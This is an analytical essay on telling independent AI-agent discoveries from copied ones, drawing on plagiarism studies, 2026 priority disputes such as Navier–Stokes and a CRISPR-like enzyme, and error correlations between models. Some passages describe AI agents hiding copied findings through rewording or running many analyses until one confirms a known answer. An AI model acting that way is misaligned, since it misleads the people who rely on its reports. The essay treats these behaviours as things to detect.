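However, an investigator shouldn't adopt the court's standard of proof. Selle had to prove copying, so he lost when the evidence was inconclusive. Inconclusive evidence about two agents doesn't show that their findings are independent, and counting the findings as separate discoveries whenever copying is unproved would overstate the evidential value of their agreement.

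Access is also much easier to prove for published work. The court contrasted Selle's case with one against George Harrison, whose "My Sweet Lord" resembled "He's So Fine", a song that had topped the American charts for five weeks. The court in that case found that Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine". A language model trained on most of the public literature has had similar exposure to any well-known paper. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that such models will reproduce ideas and proofs in new words without credit, and that users cannot reliably tell a synthesis from a paraphrase of one source.

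### Borrowing from published papers

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) measured how much AI-written research overlaps with earlier papers. They gave 13 experts in language processing a total of 50 AI-written documents: 36 new proposals, four proposals that earlier researchers had published as examples, and ten papers by an automated system called The AI Scientist. They told the experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source.

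The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method corresponds to something in one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to check the high scores. After these checks, 14% of the documents scored 5 and 10% scored 4, so 24% were paraphrased or substantially borrowed. The figure rises to 36% if it includes cases in which the earlier authors could not be reached.

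Borrowing is hard to see when the terminology changes, as in one of the published examples. The proposed method estimates how uncertain a language model is by generating several answers, comparing every pair, building a "resonance graph" from the comparisons, measuring how central each answer is, and converting the result into a probability. An earlier paper has the same steps in the same order but calls the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix". Reviewers in a previous study had judged the proposal without noticing the match, probably because nobody had asked them to look for one.

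The 24% is a rate of overlap, and not all of that overlap is necessarily copying. The experts considered only papers published before the model's training data ended, so the model could have read all of them, but it could also have arrived at some of the methods independently. The study has no comparable figure for human proposals, and experts who expect plagiarism may see too much of it. In four cases the earlier authors lowered a score by two points or more. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources. The rate may also differ for current systems, since most of the proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

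Gupta and Pruthi also tested automated detectors on 480 existing papers that they had GPT-4o disguise as new proposals. These disguised papers should be easier to catch than an unintended mixture of several sources.

| Detector | Borrowed proposals detected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 89% |
| GPT-4o with an academic search engine | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an academic search engine | 51% |
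| GPT-4o from memory | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet from memory | 1% |
| Turnitin or OpenScholar (tested on 36 proposals) | 0% |

Turnitin is commercial plagiarism software, and OpenScholar is a search system for scientific papers. The models could usually recognise the borrowing once they had the right paper, so the main difficulty was finding that paper. Finding the source is much easier within a team of agents, because an investigator can compare a report with every earlier post. However, the test couldn't measure false alarms, because every proposal in it was borrowed. A detector that labelled every proposal "plagiarised" would have scored 100%.

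### Newer tests

Methods for finding a paper's sources have improved. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams tried to trace 200 papers to their sources among 100,000 articles. A language model had written each paper by merging two to four real ones. The best system searched for each sentence separately, and its top ten results included 85% of the sources on average. Simple word matching still found 58%, because technical terms often survive paraphrase. Matching only the numbers in the papers found 17%.

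The organisers had selected papers that still contained traces of their sources, so 85% is probably too optimistic for a copier that tries to hide the copying. Every paper also had sources to find, so the contest tested searching, not whether a system can tell a borrowed paper from an original one. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), ten systems in another test detected copied or paraphrased claims more reliably than claims whose parts were spread across several earlier papers.

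Other tools compare ideas part by part. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) splits each idea into its purpose, mechanism and implementation. Engineers saw an idea with two variants and chose the variant more similar to it. The StructSim method agreed with the engineers' majority choice 87% of the time, compared with 56% for the best method based on embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning that Tang and Yang used. The ideas were for products such as a measuring cup for blind people, so the results may not carry over to research.

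The most relevant cases for detecting copying are those in which both variants had the original mechanism but only one had the original implementation. Yang and colleagues picked the right variant in 69% of these cases, compared with 14% for the best embedding method. Arbitrary choices appear in the implementation details, so a tool that ignores those details may judge two ideas very similar but miss the best evidence of how they are connected. Even StructSim gives the mechanism more weight than the implementation. That is sensible for measuring similarity, but an investigator looking for copying will often need the opposite weights.

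*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) weights each part of an idea by its rarity. If a fraction p of human papers match a similar paper on that part, a match counts for −log₂ p. For the three choices above, this gives 3.3, 4.3 and 2.3, or about 10 in total, which corresponds to the "one in 1,000" figure because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. With the rates for copies of one model, the total is only 3.1. A tool that takes its weights from human papers will therefore overstate the evidence for copying between AI agents.

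Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, measured influence more directly. They had a model write a research idea from eight papers, then removed one paper at a time and calculated how much the model's probabilities for each word of the same idea changed. For each of the idea's four parts (motivation, core idea, approach and plan for testing), the leading source was the paper whose removal made the most difference. In 79% of ideas, only one or two papers were the leading sources for all four parts. When a model wrote two ideas from the same eight papers, a given part had the same leading source in both about 40% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

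An investigator could apply the same method to a forum post by removing the post from the agent's context and checking how much the probabilities of the agent's report change. This requires the complete context and access to the model's probabilities. The scores also depend on the order of the papers. In the four models tested, the first paper received 22–35% of the measured influence even after Wang and colleagues shuffled the papers. They caution that the scores do not establish where an idea came from.

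### When the comparison misleads

An AI agent that copies a finding can quickly remove the signs by rewording the report, renaming its variables and changing a few settings. In the example above, an unconnected researcher would match A on none of the three choices 68% of the time. A copier that keeps each choice 80% of the time would do so only 0.8% of the time, so a complete mismatch would be strong evidence against copying. But a copier that rewrites more thoroughly, keeping each choice only 20% of the time, would match on none of them 51% of the time, and the mismatch would then be very weak evidence.

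A clumsy attempt to hide copying can reveal it. The Seventh Circuit cites a case in which changes to certain words in a catalogue were evidence of copying. Similarly, if two programs have different variable names but share a line of code that does nothing, the different names make copying look more likely.

An agent may also see an answer and then work out a different way to reach it. A student who sees 391 on a neighbour's paper can write 17 × 23 = 20 × 23 − 3 × 23 = 391, even if the neighbour used long multiplication. The new calculation does check the answer, but the student did not discover it independently. In experimental work, a second method may not even check the answer. Suppose a useless filter appears to work in 5% of analyses. An agent that knows the expected result and tries ten unrelated analyses has a 40% chance of finding at least one that "confirms" it. Comparing the final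 reports won't reveal this, so the investigator needs the abandoned analyses and a log of when the agent read the answer.

Agents that worked independently can look like copiers when a true result has only one natural form. Two agents that prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n² will probably both use induction, call the number n and take the same steps in the same order. The judges in Selle's case quoted an earlier ruling that simple musical themes are "likely to recur spontaneously". An investigator should set aside every detail that the result or common practice would produce anyway and compare what remains. For a short proof, nothing may remain, and the investigator then can't tell from the text whether one agent copied the other.

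Automated comparisons can add false matches. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), AI systems read earlier papers and claimed that some nearly matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they withdrew 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. This raised the share of correct claims from 32% to 64%, so more than a third of the remaining claims were still wrong.

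A missing citation is weak evidence too, because researchers often don't know the earlier work. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) collected 563 cases in which a conference reviewer objected that an earlier paper already contained the submission's idea. In 353 of them, the submission did not cite the earlier paper. Some of those researchers may have hidden a source, but others had probably never read the earlier paper.

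## Judging a disputed match when the record is incomplete

In 2026 several groups that used AI reached the same result as another group at about the same time, and some of these matches became public disputes. Nobody outside the companies has the full logs. An investigator can still learn a good deal by asking four questions about a match:

1. What did the two groups share beforehand?
2. What could have passed from one group to the other, and when?
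3. Which details of the two findings match?
4. Which missing record would settle the matter?

Whether a match was independent affects who deserves credit for the discovery and how much the second report should raise confidence that the finding is true. These questions of credit and evidence are easy to confuse. Someone who steals a valid proof deserves no credit for it, but the theorem is still true. Independent reports can also both be wrong, as they were when chemists in Florence and Illinois separately announced the discovery of element 61.

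The best-documented disputes over whether a match was independent come from mathematics and biology. Alignment research does not yet seem to have had a public dispute like this with dates and statements from both sides.

### Two papers on the same day

Unclonable encryption uses quantum physics to stop an eavesdropper from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that both become readable once the key leaks. Earlier methods were inefficient or relied on extra assumptions. In July 2026, two teams proved within hours of each other that efficient unclonable encryption is possible without those assumptions.

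According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Amit Sahai of UCLA submitted their paper at 10:35 on a Thursday morning. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted his three hours and 18 minutes later.

Sahai and Ragavan had heard the same open question earlier that month at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, and both teams gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released. Ragavan let the model work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it when necessary, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system built at UCLA that helps models pursue and criticise possible solutions.

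The two teams also had a personal link through Yao-Ting Lin, who is Ragavan's friend and Ananth's student. But Ragavan had already sent Lin his finished proof when Lin heard about the other one in a meeting with Ananth. Lin could not have carried the idea between them, since both proofs existed before he knew of either.

The three-hour gap is less remarkable than it looks. If each team had submitted at a random moment in the two weeks after the idea formed, a gap that short would have had about a 2% chance. But people mostly submit papers during working hours, and two teams that start together with the same model will probably need similar amounts of time. If both were going to finish within the same three eight-hour working days, the chance rises to about 26%. Journalists also write about papers that appear at nearly the same time, not about pairs that appear three months apart.

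A match with a third group is harder to explain. The first construction that Ananth's system proposed was essentially one that Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and her collaborators had published earlier in the year. Ananth noticed the match only just before posting the new paper, which contributed the proof that the construction gives the stronger security. Broadbent's paper may have been in the model's training data or come up in a search, or the model may have rediscovered the construction independently. Broadbent thinks the construction was, in hindsight, an obvious thing to look into, which makes rediscovery more plausible. The model's training cut-off date and the system's search logs would help to decide between these explanations.

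The most useful missing record for judging the match between the two teams is how often isolated copies of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra find a proof. If half of them do, the match would need no further explanation. Ananth had expected something like this because everybody has access to the model.

The teams have not quarreled over credit and have discussed combining their papers. Two proofs are somewhat better evidence than one, because a gap in one may not appear in the other. But the same model supplied the core ideas of both and could have made the same subtle mistake twice. A specialist reading one proof line by line would add more evidence than a third team using the same model.

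### An enzyme system and the Copenhagen team's unpublished work

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had found a new enzyme system that occurs together with an array of repeats similar to CRISPR's. CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, was first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. One agent spotted the repeats by eye, according to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026).

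Researchers at the University of Copenhagen had been working on something very similar to Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery, had not published it, and had shared it with Claude. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a report for CNN, Hunt (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the university, as calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

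Anthropic had already addressed part of the concern in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), saying that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them.

| Possible explanation | What the parties have said | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude learned of the finding in training | Anthropic denies training on user transcripts | A dated list of the training data |
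| Anthropic's biologists read the transcripts | Anthropic says they have no access | Access logs |
| Biologists steered the agents towards the finding | Anthropic says it gave only high-level direction; Mestre suspects more | Every instruction to the agents, with its date |
| Both teams noticed the same pattern in nature | Neither side has ruled this out | Both teams' search histories |

Anthropic's two statements, if accurate, deal with only the first two rows, and Mestre considers the third more likely. Steering can convey a lot in a few words. Suppose the agents could start with any of 1,000 protein families, and a biologist who has heard talk at a conference suggests ten of them. The biologist has copied nothing and may not remember the talk, but the search is now a hundred times smaller. "High-level direction" could describe that suggestion or an instruction to look for anything unusual.

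The details of the match would help too, especially any shared mistake, such as one about where a gene begins.

Whether the teams worked separately hardly affects the evidence for the repeats themselves, because any biologist can look up the sequences. It matters a great deal for Anthropic's other claim, that Claude made the discovery autonomously, because the discovery is weaker evidence of Claude's ability if a person told the agents where to look. Independence will also matter when researchers try to work out what the system does, which nobody yet knows. If two teams separately infer the same function from different experiments, their agreement will be evidence that they are right.

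Credit depends on who was first, whether or not the idea spread from one team to the other. Dated files could show that the Copenhagen team made the finding first, even if no agent at Anthropic ever saw its work. But scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, and by that rule the credit goes to Anthropic.

### A hypothesis whose parts were already in print

An earlier case from biology shows that a finding can be unpublished while most of its parts are public. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which several agents, all running on Gemini 2.0, propose hypotheses, debate them and rank them in tournaments. One test concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria inside protein shells. Biologists wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs came to exist in many species.

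A group that included José Penadés of Imperial College London had worked on the subject for about ten years and had an answer it had not yet published. Within two days the system proposed the same answer, that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of many different phages (viruses that infect bacteria), which lets them enter more kinds of host.

The test was sensible because the system could search the web and the answer was not online. But New Scientist reported in 2025 that the system had been working with a 2023 paper from Penadés's group, which described how such elements take tails from phages. Penadés told the magazine that everything was already published in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. The remaining step was to see that the tails could come from phages of many species.

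That is still useful for a machine to do, and the biologists had needed years to do it, but it is less impressive than finding the mechanism from nothing. The people who set the question already knew the answer, and their wording could have narrowed the search without their intending it. The system also offered more than one explanation, so a fair score depends on how high it ranked the correct one.

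The most useful missing evidence would come from rerunning the system without the 2023 paper, using a model trained before the paper appeared. If the system still proposed the same mechanism, the paper was not essential.

Gottweis and colleagues offered the match as evidence about their system, and the hints weaken that evidence. The hypothesis about bacteria rests on laboratory experiments that Penadés and his colleagues had already done, so it does not depend on the match.

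### Navier–Stokes: what each side says happened

OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity led to a much angrier dispute. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked for about a year on closely related problems, with help from Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can develop a singularity when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's agents proved the same kind of result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity.

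The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) lists the dates both sides gave, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) adds others.

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain their main results, including forced Euler | |
| 22 August | Verify the first AI-written proof in Lean | |
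| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears rumours and sends agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI | Asks for details and offers computing power |
| 5 September | | Agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI twice | Finishes the Lean check |
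| 7 September | Publish shortly before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Publishes |

Both sides agree that OpenAI began after some news had reached it. They disagree about whether OpenAI received anything else. Buckmaster has said he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and that he is not accusing anyone. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release.

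Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that both efforts relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their technique combines an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into one solution that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was previously rough, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth one. Both AI-assisted efforts overcame that obstacle. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the technique without a leak.

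Buckmaster was suspicious when he heard the word "forced", because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. OpenAI's account gives an innocent explanation. The official problem has four versions. Two require a proof that the fluid always stays smooth, and the other two require a proof that it breaks down and allow a smooth external force. OpenAI says it gave all four to separate groups of agents, so some would have been working on the forced versions regardless of what anyone had heard.

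### What a rumour is worth

Suppose an attempt on a famous problem costs $5 million and a company values success at $100 million. If it puts the chance of success at 2%, the expected return is $2 million, so it won't try. If it hears that a rival has just succeeded with a similar model, it may raise its estimate to 20%. The expected return is then $20 million, and the attempt is worthwhile. The company may then solve a problem it would otherwise not have tried, even though it has learned nothing about how to solve it. OpenAI's attempt did cost millions of dollars, according to Axios.

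A more detailed rumour helps a team more. Knowing the name of the problem saves the team from trying the others. Knowing that the fluid breaks down rather than stays smooth would let it drop two of the four versions. Knowing the method would help far more than either.

The surviving traces suggest that this rumour, which helped bring about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, was short on detail and mostly wrong. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of public posts from that week, includes several by Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI. He heard at third hand from an OpenAI employee that Anthropic had solved one Millennium problem, then that it had solved two, and then that the source had garbled the story. He later learned that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture "true". For Navier–Stokes, "true" would normally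 mean that the fluid stays smooth, which is the opposite of what OpenAI's agents proved. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved either problem.

OpenAI might have done the work even without the rumour. It also had a new model whose performance had jumped, and Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, thinks AI companies probably try each new model on the Millennium problems with whatever resources they can spare. The rumour may have affected when OpenAI made the attempt, and on what scale, more than whether it made one. OpenAI says that it moved its other agents to Navier–Stokes only after nearly 100 of them had solved an Euler problem in about 50 hours, and that result would have been a good reason to try Navier–Stokes without any rumour.

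It is unclear how the rumour reached OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it came from the internet. Woit could find no public trace of it before 4 September, three days after the work began, and Glazer found that none of the people spreading it at OpenAI could trace it to an outside source. The route matters because a private conversation can carry details that a viral post does not. Woit also repeats a rumour that word passed from Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic to OpenAI, perhaps with something about the methods, but he names no source, so it deserves little weight. The first messages about the rumour inside OpenAI would show what its staff knew on 1 September.

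### Training data and the two proofs

The pair had put their drafts into Codex, so OpenAI's servers held their unpublished work. In its announcement, OpenAI said that no one had accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a statement OpenAI made a day later, which called it "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training.

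The second statement covers the most important period, since the pair's main results date from mid-August. Read literally, it leaves out the project's earlier ten months, when progress was slow by Buckmaster's account, and it doesn't mention any prompts from Alpöge. The Pioneer notes that OpenAI has not published the materials behind its investigation.

Outsiders can check, without OpenAI's help, whether its data policy allowed training on the pair's drafts. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business products by default. If the pair used only accounts that OpenAI excludes from training, their drafts should never have entered the training data. *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* (The Next Web) lists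 the pair's products and plans, along with the agents' logs, among the facts that would settle the dispute.

The proofs are mixed evidence. OpenAI says that they "differ significantly". Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI solved its Euler problem by a totally different method, but that its Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's. Both descriptions can be right, because two proofs can share a strategy but use different constructions throughout.

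The Euler results count in OpenAI's favour. Its agents proved a blow-up with no external force, a different theorem from Alpöge and Buckmaster's, so it is not obvious that they needed help with the rest. But Alpöge's first impression was that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof looked closer to an unpublished Euler proof of his and Buckmaster's than to the one they published. A resemblance to unpublished work would be more worrying than a resemblance to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. However, Alpöge had only begun to read the proof, and two teams that extend the same published technique may well extend it in the same direction.

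Several teams were converging on the same small area, which makes a match between two of them less surprising. Within three hours of the pair's announcement, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and two colleagues announced a singularity in the unforced Euler equations, found with a neural network built around the physics. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that they had not yet rigorously proved the singularity's stability.

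The agents' logs would be the most valuable record. They contain 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, and an investigator could search them for the first appearance of the decisive idea and see what the agent had read just before. OpenAI says it used Codex to collect the best insights from each group and passed them to other groups in follow-up prompts, so the investigator would need those prompts as well. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. The case for copying would be strong if the idea arrived complete in a prompt from outside, and very weak if it grew step by step out of the agents' own failed attempts. The logs could not rule out an influence through training, because it would not appear in any message.

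OpenAI says the rumour influenced its decision to start, so on the present record the Navier–Stokes result is not an independent discovery in the strict sense, which excludes even a hint. Outsiders can't rule out that the pair's method reached the agents, but nobody has produced evidence that it did, and the published technique is enough to explain the similarity.

### Who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes

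Lean has checked the proof, so the dispute is over credit. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on forced Euler, claims Navier–Stokes for itself, and does not intend to claim the prize money. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, twice proposed removing Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works at Anthropic. Bubeck denies trying to take credit for Alpöge's work away from him. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to sign OpenAI's work. Bubeck has apologised for asking, during the same call, why anyone would risk their career over such accusations. The conversations were private, and no independent party has checked either account.

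Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, gave the most credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa rather than to either side, calling them the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper names OpenAI as its author while acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

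Disputes like this are older than AI. In a comment on Woit's post, Peter Shor recalls someone who mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university. Soon afterwards that researcher posted a similar result, and there was little anyone could do about it. Shor thinks the truth about Navier–Stokes may eventually come out because so many people are looking into it.

### When a computer has checked both proofs

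Independence matters least for results like the proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI published just before Thanksgiving 2026. *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, reports that Anthropic released a proof that two classes of problems, VP and VNP, are different, and that OpenAI released its own a few hours later. Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in 1979. Both proofs concern the permanent of a table of numbers, a sum much like the determinant but without the minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for large tables, but the proofs show that no equally fast method exists for permanents.

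Lean has verified both proofs, so the second adds almost no evidence that the formal statement is true, whether or not the companies worked separately. But Lean cannot check whether that statement expresses what Valiant meant. If two teams separately translate his conjecture into Lean and arrive at equivalent statements, their agreement is a useful check on the translation.

Independent work becomes more valuable when part of a proof is missing. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with no external force, which many mathematicians regard as the real problem. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, wrote the next day that the pair had not yet released a numerical calculation the argument depends on. Until they do, a second team that got the same numbers with its own code would add real support, but much less if it had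 started from the pair's program.

Alignment findings usually have no proof to check, so it still matters whether a match counts as evidence for them. The nearest case is the two agent fleets that each cited Claude's share of the changes to Inspect's code as evidence of Claude's influence on safety researchers. The record is better than in any of the public disputes because one research group ran both fleets, but no program can check the fleets' conclusion, and somebody would have to study the researchers to find out whether it is right.

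## Calculating how much an agreement is worth

When no program can check a conclusion, the value of agreement between agents depends mostly on what the agents had in common. A reader can calculate the effect of a common source.

### Jurors who share one body of evidence

The Condorcet jury theorem is the classic argument for trusting a large group. If each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors err independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, objected that real jurors all hear the same evidence instead of each observing the crime. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene, the hair can mislead a jury of any size.

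In their model, the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects each vote. Jurors interpret the evidence separately, and each has a better-than-even chance of interpreting it as an ideal reader would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal reader. But the probability that the majority is right approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

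Dietrich and List show why the classical assumption that jurors err independently fails. Suppose an outsider knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". The outsider should now expect the eleventh to do the same, because the evidence must be badly misleading. If the jurors erred independently, the first ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

The same limit applies to agents that interpret one benchmark run. Suppose the run is favourable for 90% of methods that work and 10% of methods that don't, and each agent independently interprets it correctly 80% of the time. A favourable report from one agent has a likelihood ratio of 2.8. Three unanimous reports have a ratio of 7.9 and five have 8.9. More reports make it more certain that the run was favourable, but a favourable run has a ratio of only 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so no number of reports can exceed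 that. A reader who initially gives the method a 10% chance of working can therefore raise that to at most 50%.

### The effective number of sources

Researchers can measure how much models have in common by asking them many questions with known answers. They score each model 1 for every question it gets wrong and 0 for every question it gets right. The error correlation between two models, ρ, is the correlation between their lists of scores. If ρ is 1, both models err on exactly the same questions, and if ρ is 0, knowing where one errs doesn't help predict where the other errs.

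Correlated errors make an average less precise. If n sources each have an error variance of σ² and every pair has the correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent sources, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. So the n correlated sources give an average as precise as that of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective number. Dividing the top and bottom by n gives 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). The term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero as n grows but never becomes negative, so the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

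| Number of sources | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Upper limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The idea is much older than language models. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

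An experiment in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows the effect of treating reports from the same source as independent. A small language model read short memos about invented companies and estimated each company's revenue. The figures in each memo differed somewhat from the true revenue, so even a perfect reader would have been slightly wrong. Bara combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated 95% intervals. With one report per company, the interval contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, the interval was far too narrow and contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. With 16 reports on 16 different memos, the rate was 93%.

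Repeated readings of one memo still had some value, since they averaged out part of the model's reading errors. So counting all reports from one source as a single report can discount them too much. Bara also proves that it is impossible to determine the right discount from the reports alone. Suppose two reports agree, each is right 70% of the time, and the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand. The claim has a 70% chance of being true if one report is a copy, and an 84.5% chance if they are independent. A reader who sees only the reports has to give the same probability in both cases, and will be at least seven percentage points off in one of them.

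The effective number measures precision, not accuracy, and **it is not a likelihood ratio**. Ten coins tossed separately have an effective number of ten, but they provide no evidence about a research finding. The effective number also can't be used as an exponent. If ten agreeing reports have an effective number of four, multiplying four likelihood ratios together can give a result about forty times too high, as the example of a shared flaw below shows.

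### Measured correlations between models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. Its main group had ten judges, from five small open models with two prompt styles each. On 1,133 pairs of answers, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Varying the prompt hardly helped, because judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style.

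Better models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and chose correctly 92% of the time on average, but their error correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Copies of one model can share errors even more often. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model interpreting a teammate's behaviour were all wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, depending on the model.

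Weaker models made different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83, but the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3% with an effective number of only 1.4, so choosing judges by effective number alone would have selected the less accurate group.

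*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models gave the same wrong answers, which is closer to what happens when two agents report the same false finding. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random. A third is probably too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. It is harder to explain in this way why more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

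*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 already resolved questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. Part of this correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always answer 50% will be too high by 0.5 on every "no" and too low by 0.5 on every "yes", so their errors will have a correlation of 1 even if they have nothing else in common. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so the models do look unusually alike if the human figures use the same measure.

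Fermi problems ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open models. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and a random remainder. Averaging the answers of many copies removes the remainder but not the average error, which accounted for about 91% of the variance. Thirty copies were therefore worth about 1.1 independent agents, and the typical team of thirty had an error only 1.7% lower than a single agent's.

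Discussion made the agents agree without making them much more accurate. After three rounds in which teammates read one another's answers, the spread within teams had shrunk by 93%, but the error shared by copies of the same model was unchanged. Mixing five models of similar ability reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made up of copies of just one of those models. No mixture was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The models were small and had their reasoning modes switched off, so stronger agents might do better.

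| Group | Study | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models with two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three frontier models from different companies | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The same six and five small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |
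| Three forecasting models from different companies | Spiro | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Thirty copies of one small model | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 1.1 |

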